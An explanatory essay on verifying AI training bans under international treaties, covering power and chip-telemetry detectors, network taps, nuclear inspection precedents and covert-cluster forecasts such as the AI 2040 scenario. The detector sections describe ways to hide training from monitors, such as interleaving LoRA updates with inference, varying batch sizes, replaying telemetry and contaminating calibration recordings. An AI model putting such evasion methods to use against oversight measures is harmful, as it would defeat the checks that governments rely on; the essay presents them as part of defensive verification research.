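Drives record how many hours they have run, and dust and wear show roughly how long a server has been in use, but none of this shows what the server calculated. AI chips have no equivalent of americium, which builds up in plutonium after separation and lets inspectors estimate when the separation took place.

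### From a building to a forbidden run

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and inspectors walk into an unlisted building full of servers. To prove that the state broke the ban, they would have to establish everything in the left-hand column of the table.

| What inspectors must show | Evidence they would need | What the state could still say |
|---|---|---|
| The building is a datacenter | Server racks, cooling units, a substation | Datacenters are legal |
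| It holds AI chips | A look inside the servers, serial numbers | The chips run weather simulations or answer users' questions |
| The chips trained a model | Partly trained copies of the model, training software, data or logs | The model was small |
| The training exceeded 10^24 FLOP | The number of chips, how long they ran and what share of the time they spent on this model | There were several runs, each below the limit |
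| The treaty forbade that run | The list of licences and exemptions | The run had a licence |

Inspectors could establish the first two points in an afternoon. Whether they could establish the third depends heavily on when they arrive. During training, chips hold the model's weights in memory along with gradients and running averages of earlier gradients. Chips used only to answer questions need the weights but not the gradients or averages. All of this is lost from memory when the power goes off. Copies of the model on the site's drives last longer, but if the owner has encrypted them, deleting a short key makes them unreadable in seconds.

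Electricity records are better for showing that a site obeyed the limit than for showing that it broke it. H100s would need about 360 megawatt-hours to perform 10^24 FLOP at full rated speed, and about 900 at a more realistic 40 percent. A site that had used only 300 megawatt-hours since it opened could not have broken the limit with those chips. A site that had used 3,000 might have broken it, but it might also have only been serving a popular model.

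*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, develops this idea into a formula for the maximum amount of hidden computation that a given power record allows. The bound is deliberately cautious, so on its own it could still let a cheater hide some computation. Inspectors can tighten it sharply by rerunning the declared work to measure how much power it needs.

Some treaty drafts allow large training runs, so inspectors may not be able to tell from a datacenter's logs alone whether a run was legal. Under the draft by Miotti and colleagues, a run of 10^26 FLOP would be legal with a licence and illegal without one, and the logs could be the same in both cases.

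### Making the undeclared site the breach

Most of these difficulties disappear if the treaty also requires states to declare their AI chips, because an undeclared cluster is then a breach whatever it was computing, even if the owner has wiped every drive.

Nuclear safeguards already work this way. When the IAEA's board found Syria in breach in 2011, it had to show only that Syria had built a reactor without declaring it, not that Assad wanted a bomb.

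A strict rule would also catch people who meant no harm. A university with three unregistered AI servers, holding 24 chips in total, would break the 16-chip limit that Scher and colleagues propose. The IAEA's board faced a similar problem in 2004, when South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched 0.2 grams of uranium four years earlier without reporting it. The board expressed serious concern but did not formally find South Korea in non-compliance. The enforcers of an AI treaty would need the same freedom to treat 24 undeclared chips differently from 24,000.

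The rule can't settle what a state does at a datacenter it has declared. A government could list the site, describe it as a weather centre and train a forbidden model there. But the treaty can make the owner prove what the chips are doing as a condition of running them. Kimpson (2026) points out in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* that if the owner has to declare every job, anything else the chips do is a violation by definition.

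### Checking the owner's records

This way of proving use goes back to Shavit (2023). *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed that the software built into each chip should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory for inspectors to retrieve later. The developer would keep records of the training run that produced those weights, and governments would track the chip supply so that nobody could gather unmonitored chips.

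Inspectors could catch a hidden run without checking every chip. If a tenth of a site's chips had worked on it, a random check of 50 chips would miss all of them only about one time in 200. To test the owner's training records, inspectors could take two copies of a model saved at different points in training, then retrain from the first copy on chips they trust, using the data recorded between the two. If this reproduces the second copy, the record is probably genuine.

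Researchers have tried such reruns on small models. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they finish their calculations, so an honest rerun may not match exactly. Inspectors have to allow for some mismatch, which a cheater can try to exploit. The chips must also be trustworthy. Baker and colleagues list insecure hardware and untrusted suppliers among the main problems with using chips' own security features, and note that insecure chips might need replacing.

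Another approach is to record the data that enters and leaves the datacenter. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every data line between the cluster and the outside world. The device computes a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. Inspectors receive only the hashes. Later they can pick some at random and require the owner to produce the original traffic in a secure facility, where the declared work would be rerun to check whether it explains that traffic.

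The device can't stop someone from training a forbidden model inside the datacenter, but it would make the model hard to send out secretly. An employee could also carry the weights out on a drive, so the design requires physical monitoring of the whole site. The design avoids the long-standing arms control problem that neither side trusts electronics made by the other. Simple optical splitters let the owner see everything the device sends to the inspectors. In April 2026 the device was still a design, although Cankaya and colleagues thought a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

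### Listening to the power supply

Other tests measure the electricity the chips use, which follows a distinctive rhythm during training. Training repeatedly pauses to update the model's weights, a step that answering questions never requires. Memory speed limits the update, so the processor does less work and briefly draws less current.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of the current while the chip trained or ran one of 17 language models, or did one of 25 other kinds of work, such as scientific computing. They then trained a program on recordings of some of the models and tested how well it classified recordings of the others.

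Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways to hide training from the program. Each reduced training speed by between 28 and 69 percent. The most effective was to train only a small add-on to the model (a technique called LoRA) and scatter its updates among long stretches of ordinary question answering. After they added a rule that checks for the dip in current during an update, the program caught nearly all of these runs.

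In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to detect disguised training from readings that Nvidia chips already provide once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They tested nine types of chip and 20 families of disguise over five rounds, improving the disguises and the detector in turn. Their detector wrongly flagged about 3 percent of runs that were not training. However, the owner controls the software that reports these readings and could replay readings recorded during innocent work. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume that the chips have a built-in mechanism to prevent this.

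Kimpson taught a program to recognize the owner's declared work and flag everything else, rather than to recognize training. On one H200, he hid episodes of training, from 5 seconds to 4 minutes long, among ordinary question answering. The program caught them with a median delay of 3 seconds and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, most of which was idle time. That rate is tolerable for a single chip, but 1,000 chips with a probe each would produce more than 100 false alarms an hour, although inspectors could ignore alarms that didn't come from many chips at once.

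Kimpson also found ways to break his own method. The program has to learn from recordings made on the owner's chips, so a dishonest owner can run some training while the inspectors record. Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches of declared work used to set the alarm threshold, and the program then missed the best-hidden training. It raised no extra alarms afterwards, so nobody would have noticed the tampering. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings and regularly run test training that closely resembles declared work, to check that the alarm still sounds.

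He also tested two programs published by Gargiulo and Kulp on his own recordings. One detected all the training he had hidden beside declared work, but it also flagged every recording of the chip processing users' prompts, which is innocent. The other rarely made that mistake but completely missed the best-hidden run. Differences between the two teams' equipment may explain some of these errors. Even so, inspectors could not assume that a detector developed in one laboratory would work in another datacenter.

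A single meter on a site's main supply would be less intrusive than a probe on every chip. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause together to exchange data, roughly once a second. Scher and Thiergart note that when Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, these synchronised changes moved the datacenter's power use by tens of megawatts within moments. They think an owner could probably hide some of these swings cheaply, for example by adding servers to a job gradually.

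Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this idea on simulated data. Their program follows the rhythm even as it drifts, and needs only two meter readings a second. Only one of eight ways to hide the rhythm worked well, which was to greatly vary how much data the chips process in each step. In its strongest form, this method escaped detection in 73 percent of five-minute checks, but the program caught 87 percent of such runs after a full day. The irregular steps also make training less efficient, so a developer would need 93 percent more computation to reach the same result, and a month-long run would take nearly two months.

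| Test | Tried on | Result | What the owner must allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip logs and reruns (Shavit) | Reruns on small models, no complete system | Not measured | Special chip software and stored training records |
| Network taps (Cankaya and colleagues) | Nothing yet | Not measured | Devices on every data line and a guarded site |
| Built-in chip readings (Rahman and Tajdari) | Nine types of chip, up to eight at a time | 98.2% accuracy, 43 to 87% on the hardest disguised work | Chips that stop the owner from altering readings |
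| Probe on the chip's power cable (Gargiulo and Kulp) | One H200 | 97% accuracy; caught 48 to 88% of the best disguise, or at least 98% with the extra rule | A probe inside the server |
| Probe, compared with declared work (Kimpson) | One H200 | All 188 hidden episodes caught | A probe and supervised recordings |
| Meter on the whole site (Kimpson and colleagues) | Simulation only | At least 96% of undisguised runs caught | A meter on the main supply |

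These results come from small experiments. Kimpson's model had 168 million weights, and DeepSeek-V3 has about 4,000 times as many. Nobody has published a test of any of these methods on a working cluster of thousands of chips. A steady rhythm also doesn't prove training. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a batch of routine calculations or a chip's own power controller can produce a similar one.

Every test in the table also needs the owner's cooperation. Someone has to enter the building to attach the probe that measures current, though Kimpson describes the current as a signal that outsiders can measure without the operator's help. At a covert site, no probe would be in place until inspectors brought one, and the state could then run weather simulations until they left. Kimpson's method would not help much on a short visit, since with recordings from a single day it wrongly flagged 29 percent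 of the same work on other days.

Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on datacenter computations today but could do so after about five years of serious effort. They think satellites and spies can show roughly how much a rival is investing in chips and power, but cannot reliably show what the chips compute. Tests of those computations would therefore mainly protect against cheating at declared sites. If the tests worked, a government that wanted to cheat would have more reason to use a covert site. If inspectors found one, the main violation they could prove would be the failure to declare it.

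### Getting through the door

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also requires the host to let inspectors in.

In principle, the IAEA can request a special inspection almost anywhere in a country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. It has requested only two. In 1992 Romania's new government invited one, which confirmed that the communist regime had secretly separated about a tenth of a gram of plutonium.

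The other request, in February 1993, concerned North Korea. American satellite photographs suggested that North Korea had buried and camouflaged a store of reprocessing waste near Yongbyon, and waste from the undeclared operations could have shown how much plutonium was missing. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, asked to inspect that site and another one. North Korea replied that both were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme. The IAEA's board, which had seen the photographs, gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, but in June it suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect.

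In 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors measure selected rods. Those measurements could have shown how long the fuel had been in the reactor. The International Atomic Energy Agency had proved within a year that North Korea's declaration was wrong, but it never got to sample the two sites.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the host cannot refuse. The convention's executive council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. But no government has requested one. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence, could face a demand for an inspection in return, and would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing.

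In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. After nine months of negotiation and a promise of food aid, an American team inspected the site and found empty tunnels unsuited to a reactor. A government deciding whether to accuse another of hiding a datacenter would also remember the false accusation against Iraq in 2003.

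The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules would suit AI badly in one respect. They let a host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons through "managed access", which can include covering equipment and logging off computers. This hardly hinders a chemical inspector, because the evidence is in the tanks and pipes. An AI inspector who could not look at the computers could only count the chips. The count would be enough if the undeclared site were itself the breach, but it would not prove what the chips had computed.

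Delay would also hinder inspectors more at a datacenter than at a nuclear site. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the host up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country before it must let them past the perimeter. In 2012 the IAEA asked to visit a building at Parchin, an Iranian military base where it suspected past experiments with explosives for a bomb. Iran did not let it in until September 2015, after satellite images had shown crews demolishing structures, scraping away soil and laying asphalt. Samples still contained two particles of processed uranium, but the agency said that was too few to show that nuclear material had been used there.

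A datacenter owner would need far less than three years to remove evidence, and could delete the encryption keys before the inspectors reached the site. Hiding the chips would take longer. The 125 servers that hold 1,000 H100s weigh about 16 tonnes, or one lorry load, so 100,000 chips would fill about a hundred lorries. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors check vehicles leaving a site while they wait for access, and the same power in an AI treaty would make a quick removal risky. The treaty could also require the host to leave every machine in place, but inspectors would have to rely on satellites or informants to detect anything moved before they arrived.

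Military secrecy would be a stronger excuse for AI than it was for North Korea's waste. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI chips for secret work, and neither the United States nor China would let the other read its data. Baker is fairly optimistic about this because the United States and the Soviet Union eventually told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were and let inspectors in. Those inspectors mostly counted and measured missiles, without needing to see inside the warheads. Counting chips and reading serial numbers is closer to that than examining what the chips have computed, which is another argument for a rule about sites. A chip count could still reveal how much computing capacity a military has.

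Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach in its own right. A state could then gain no legal advantage by obstructing inspectors, though they still would not know what was in the building. The IAEA's board did much the same with North Korea on 1 April 1993, less than two months after Blix's request, when it found the country in breach and reported it to the UN Security Council. In May the Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty.

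## Models and forecasts of detection in time

Inspectors are too late if they prove a violation after the state has what it wanted. For AI, estimates of how much time inspectors would have can be based only on calculations about training runs and a few forecasts, the most detailed of which dates from July 2026.

### Weeks for uranium, hours for a training run

The IAEA's goal of detecting a diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month is based on an estimate of how fast a state could turn the material into weapon parts. The agency assumes seven to ten days for uranium metal and one to three weeks for uranium oxide. It allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing.

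Analysts of Iran's programme use a similar measure called breakout time, the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it stopped complying. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more by limiting its centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. The stock matters because a plant with 1,000 P-2 centrifuges would need about a year to make one significant quantity from natural uranium, but less than a week starting from uranium enriched to 60 percent. These figures leave out the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges and build the weapon.

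The time an AI training run takes to pass a proposed compute limit is the limit divided by the cluster's speed, which depends on the number of chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of rated speed performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
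| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 2 months |

Under the loosest bans, inspectors would have most of a year to find a cluster of 100,000 chips after it started running, but under the strictest bans the run would finish before they could arrange travel.

Unemployment Labs, an independent research group, found that the random numbers used to set a model's starting values have a pattern that depends partly on the type of chip, and that traces of it survive in the finished model. From these traces, the group concluded that six recent Chinese models had started training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need an American licence for export to China. According to Barik, in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips*, the method was right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. It identifies only the chips that set the starting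 values, and other chips may have done the rest of the training.

The group estimated that five of the runs together needed about 12,000 Blackwell chips, with a plausible range of 7,000 to 22,000. Two of the largest, for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each needed thousands of chips for two to three months, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise*. If an average run used 2,400 chips for 75 days, and a Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, it took about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A run that large would break two of the four proposed bans, but its cluster would draw about 4 megawatts before cooling, less than half the power at which satellites reliably detect datacenters. These estimates depend on guesses about how long and how efficiently the companies trained.

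The fingerprints are an exception to the rule that training leaves no physical evidence, but finding them requires access to the model. DeepSeek published V4 in April 2026 and the analysis came out about seven months later, but a state that had trained a model in secret would not publish it.

A state could also save time by starting from an existing model, much as Iran could by starting from uranium already enriched to 60 percent. Most leading Chinese companies let anyone download their best models. Further training of a finished model, known as post-training, takes far less computation than making one. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban it above a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass that limit in 42 minutes, and a cluster of 1,000 would pass it in three days.

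### Finding the site before it runs

If the limit is low, outsiders have to find the cluster while the state is still building it or collecting the chips. Monthly visits don't help against a seven-hour run, and neither does a right to demand an inspection if the host has days to comply.

Building a cluster can also be quick. xAI says it set up the first 100,000 chips of Colossus in an existing Memphis factory in 122 days. A state that has to hide its power lines and purchases would probably take longer. Iran worked on Fordow for seven years without installing a centrifuge.

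Nuclear sites with known starting dates stayed out of public view for a median of four to five years, which gives a rough idea of the odds of detection. If the chance of exposure were the same every month, a median of four and a half years would mean about 1.3 percent a month. The table applies that rate to a cluster of 100,000 H100s, from the start of construction until the training run passes the limit.

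| Time to build | Chance of exposure before 10^24 FLOP | Chance of exposure before 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5% | 16% |
| 2 years | 27% | 35% |

If a state takes two years to build the site, the choice of limit makes little difference, because most of the time before the site passes a limit comes before its chips are switched on. If the state builds in four months, outsiders would need a 44 percent chance of finding the site each month to have a 90 percent chance of finding it before it passes the strictest limit.

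The real odds of detection could be higher or lower than these. Governments often suspected a nuclear site before the public heard of it, and a 130-megawatt cluster is easier to see than a centrifuge hall. But the median comes only from sites that somebody eventually exposed, and a smaller cluster would give off fewer signs. The risk also varies over time, jumping when a state orders equipment or brings in builders.

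The IAEA's one-month detection goal applies to material that inspectors already monitor, and breakout estimates also start from known plants. If a state uses a secret plant instead, which analysts call "sneakout", outsiders don't know when to start counting, and the same is true of any covert AI cluster.

### The hidden cluster in *AI 2040*

The most detailed forecast of a covert AI project is in *AI 2040*, a long scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommend the deal but don't predict it, because they don't expect governments to behave so sensibly. They do intend its consequences as predictions. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse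 avoidance* said the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale" in its view of world leaders.

The deal has to work even if each side cheats as much as it can. The two governments control new chips at the few factories that make them, locate existing chips, and move nearly all of them into licensed datacenters that the other side can inspect. The scenario's team expects to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text. Most of the chips are in datacenters too large to hide, and the team would trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

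The remaining 1.5 percent is close to the pessimistic end of the team's range. They assumed that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both its effort and American enforcement are competent. They estimate with 80 percent confidence that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median estimate was about 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that the United States discovers the project later. The covert project in the scenario has about 500,000, or 0.25 percent of the world total.

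A covert project with half a million chips could break every proposed training ban within two months. The team still expects it to progress slowly, because AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as for the final training run. In the scenario, about half of the world's chips are used for AI research, so the covert project has one chip for every 200 used in legal research. According to Alexander, the team concluded that the covert project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The scenario's governments therefore try to solve the main safety problems within about ten years.

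The team acknowledges that this is uncertain. Its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and they list the subject among those that most need further research. They think the United States would very likely detect a project with 500,000 chips even with today's methods, but they are more confident about the late 2030s, when they expect reliable lie detectors and better ways to monitor chips.

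Current evidence suggests that the team's estimate of hidden chips is too low. Epoch AI has traced only 78 percent of today's chips to an owner, though governments with access to company records should do much better. Its median estimate of smuggling to China is about 3 percent of the world's stock, more than twice the top of the team's range. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* cites Epoch's estimate that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it. The smuggling and hidden-chip estimates aren't directly comparable, because China would presumably declare many of its smuggled chips, which companies are using for ordinary business and a deal would make legal. Smugglers have also faced much weaker controls than the scenario assumes. But a government that has already brought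 in that many chips without sales records would start the deal with a large stock of chips it could choose to hide.

### How long the decade would last

The claim that a covert project would need more than a decade depends mainly on how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI estimated that the computation a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

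Suppose the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year from the roughly 6 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4 in July 2025. They would reach about 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP at the start of 2029. A covert project with 500,000 H100s could perform about 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP a year, so it would need roughly 27 years to match such a run using the methods of 2029. If better methods become available, the project would do best to wait for some of them before starting.

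| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Time for the covert project to match an early-2029 run |
|---|---|
| None | 27 years |
| 1.5-fold | 8 years |
| 3-fold | 4 years |

This is not the team's own model, and matching a 2029 AI model is not the same as gaining a decisive advantage. Still, the result shows why slowing algorithmic progress is such a large part of the scenario. The team reasons that methods spread to covert projects but chips do not, so the legal companies should improve their models mostly by adding chips.

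The plan also makes that harder by requiring companies to publish their AI research so that everyone can see what the others are doing. A covert project could read all of it. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI models to keep learning while in use. This would be a "huge gift" to any covert project, and the two presidents eventually ban that line of work.

In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that researchers who are allowed to talk freely will probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Limits on big datacenters would then fail. People usually cite the human brain as evidence that such an algorithm exists. A common but very uncertain estimate is that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, the same as one H100. Twenty years at that speed comes to 6 × 10^23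 FLOP, below the threshold of even the strictest proposed training ban. If someone learned to train an AI as efficiently as a person learns, a site with 1,000 chips would be more than enough.

The reader wanted legal penalties for spreading new AI methods, security clearances for researchers, and Chinese officials permanently present in American laboratories. A member of the team replied that the plan already includes serious attempts to slow algorithmic progress, and that such restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. Another participant pointed out that if secret projects gave only Washington and Beijing an extremely efficient method, each could run it without the other finding out, and the deal would depend on both choosing not to. The reader conceded that this would still be very bad, and said the main benefit of secrecy was delay.

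Another participant defended the team's view by claiming that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on a lot of computing power, so a small project could not discover much by itself. He gave no source. Even if he is right, a covert project could copy what others discover.

China's AI companies offer some evidence of how far a shortage of chips sets AI development back. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by 80,000 Hours, reports that their best models score about as well on tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, although the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power. If a project with one sixteenth of the computing power falls only half a year behind, a project with a two-hundredth might not fall ten years behind. But the Chinese companies work in the open, and 80,000 Hours argues that they could not have kept up without American help. A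 covert project would have to do without foreign suppliers and most of its country's researchers. It might also have nobody ahead of it to imitate, because the treaty would hold everyone else back.

Stealing a model would be quicker than training one. In the scenario, datacenters have such slow outside connections that sending out a model's weights would take decades, and guards search people for USB drives. A two-terabyte model would take 20 years to send at about 25 kilobits a second, which is slower than a dial-up modem. These measures don't help with models that are already public or were copied before the deal. A later treaty is therefore weaker, because a covert project would start with better models and have less left to do. The scenario's deal starts about a year before AI could fully take over the work of programmers, and the team says covert projects would worry them much more if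 it started later.

### Falling thresholds

Koopmanschap and Barten approach the same problem by looking at the treaty's limits. They divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping monitored datacenters from breaking the rules, making sure new chips go into monitored datacenters, and finding hidden chips. For each task, they ask how small a violating cluster could be before the available methods stop working.

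Monitoring works much the same whether a violation takes 100,000 chips or 100, because inspectors watch each chip. If they cannot tell what a datacenter is doing, they can cut its power. Tracking new chips from the factory also works for small violations, but enforcement would cost more because more people could commit them.

Finding hidden chips gets much harder as the limit falls, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. Yet in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, two of the four treaty drafts that set a threshold, those by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, contain no measures for finding hidden capacity, such as satellites, power monitoring or even whistleblower protection.

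A treaty's limit must fall over time to keep covering the same capabilities. If the computation needed for a dangerous model falls threefold a year, a model that requires 100,000 H100s today would require 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in a little over four. Chips also do about 1.6 times as much computation per watt each year. Together, the two trends would cut the site's power draw from 130 megawatts to 10 in less than 20 months, and to little more than one after three years. The smallest site that satellites reliably recognise draws about 10 megawatts.

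A treaty that restricted research and chip production would slow both trends. Nobody knows whether the threefold rate applies to the most dangerous capabilities, which researchers have not yet reached. Even at half that pace, satellites would no longer be able to detect the site after a little over three years. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem because physics sets how much uranium a bomb needs. Centrifuges made enrichment plants much smaller, but the IAEA has not had to keep lowering its 25-kilogram threshold.

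Because progress on detection may be harder than on the other two tasks, Koopmanschap and Barten do not conclude that researchers should work mainly on it. Alexander writes that once requirements fall far enough for someone to train a dangerous AI on an ordinary university's hardware, no deal between governments that distrust each other can work, so they should get what they need from a deal within a few decades.

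### What a secret lead would have to be worth

A government deciding whether to cheat would weigh the value of a secret lead against the harm of getting caught. If the chance of timely detection is p, cheating is worthwhile when the value of the lead is more than p / (1 − p) times the harm. That multiple is nine if the chance of detection is 90 percent, but only about a nineteenth at the 5 percent that the nuclear record implies for a quick build.

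The value of a lead depends on what others can do once they discover it. A covert cluster of 100,000 H100s needs nine and a half months to reach 10^27 FLOP, but a rival that switched 10 million monitored chips to the same training would finish in three days. The large legal stock of chips in *AI 2040* therefore makes a small hidden stock less valuable, but it would also let every government start forbidden training quickly if the deal collapsed. If the world had dismantled its chip industry, or capped production as Scher and colleagues propose, rivals would have far fewer chips to respond with, and 100,000 hidden chips could be a real advantage.

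People disagree about how long a lead must be to matter. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that AI will advance fast enough for an eight-month lead to bring dominance, or that China would see the danger even if it did. A member of the scenario's team replied that a gap of a few months could be fatal. The American lead of about half a year has so far not given the United States control over China. The argument that months could be decisive assumes that AI will soon do most AI research, so that whoever is ahead pulls away. If that is wrong, a covert project would have to stay hidden for years to gain much.

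The consequences of discovery are just as uncertain. *AI 2040* relies on a threat its team calls "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country can destroy the other's datacenters if it cheats. The essay objects that this is a poor copy of nuclear deterrence, because radar can show that missiles are in the air, while the evidence of a dangerous AI project would be a judgement by experts who often disagree. The accuser would also lose its own datacenters if it carried out the threat, so a government would hesitate to act without proof. The team replied that this arrangement is still better than no deal, and that it would accept a better one if somebody proposed it.

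Koopmanschap and Barten do not include the response to a violation in their analysis. If the accuser needs two months to convince its allies and decide what to do, outsiders have to find the site two months before the training run ends. Under the loosest bans, a state with 100,000 chips would still be training at that point. Under the strictest, outsiders would have to find the site at least two months before the chips were switched on, when the only evidence might be an empty hall and an order for transformers.
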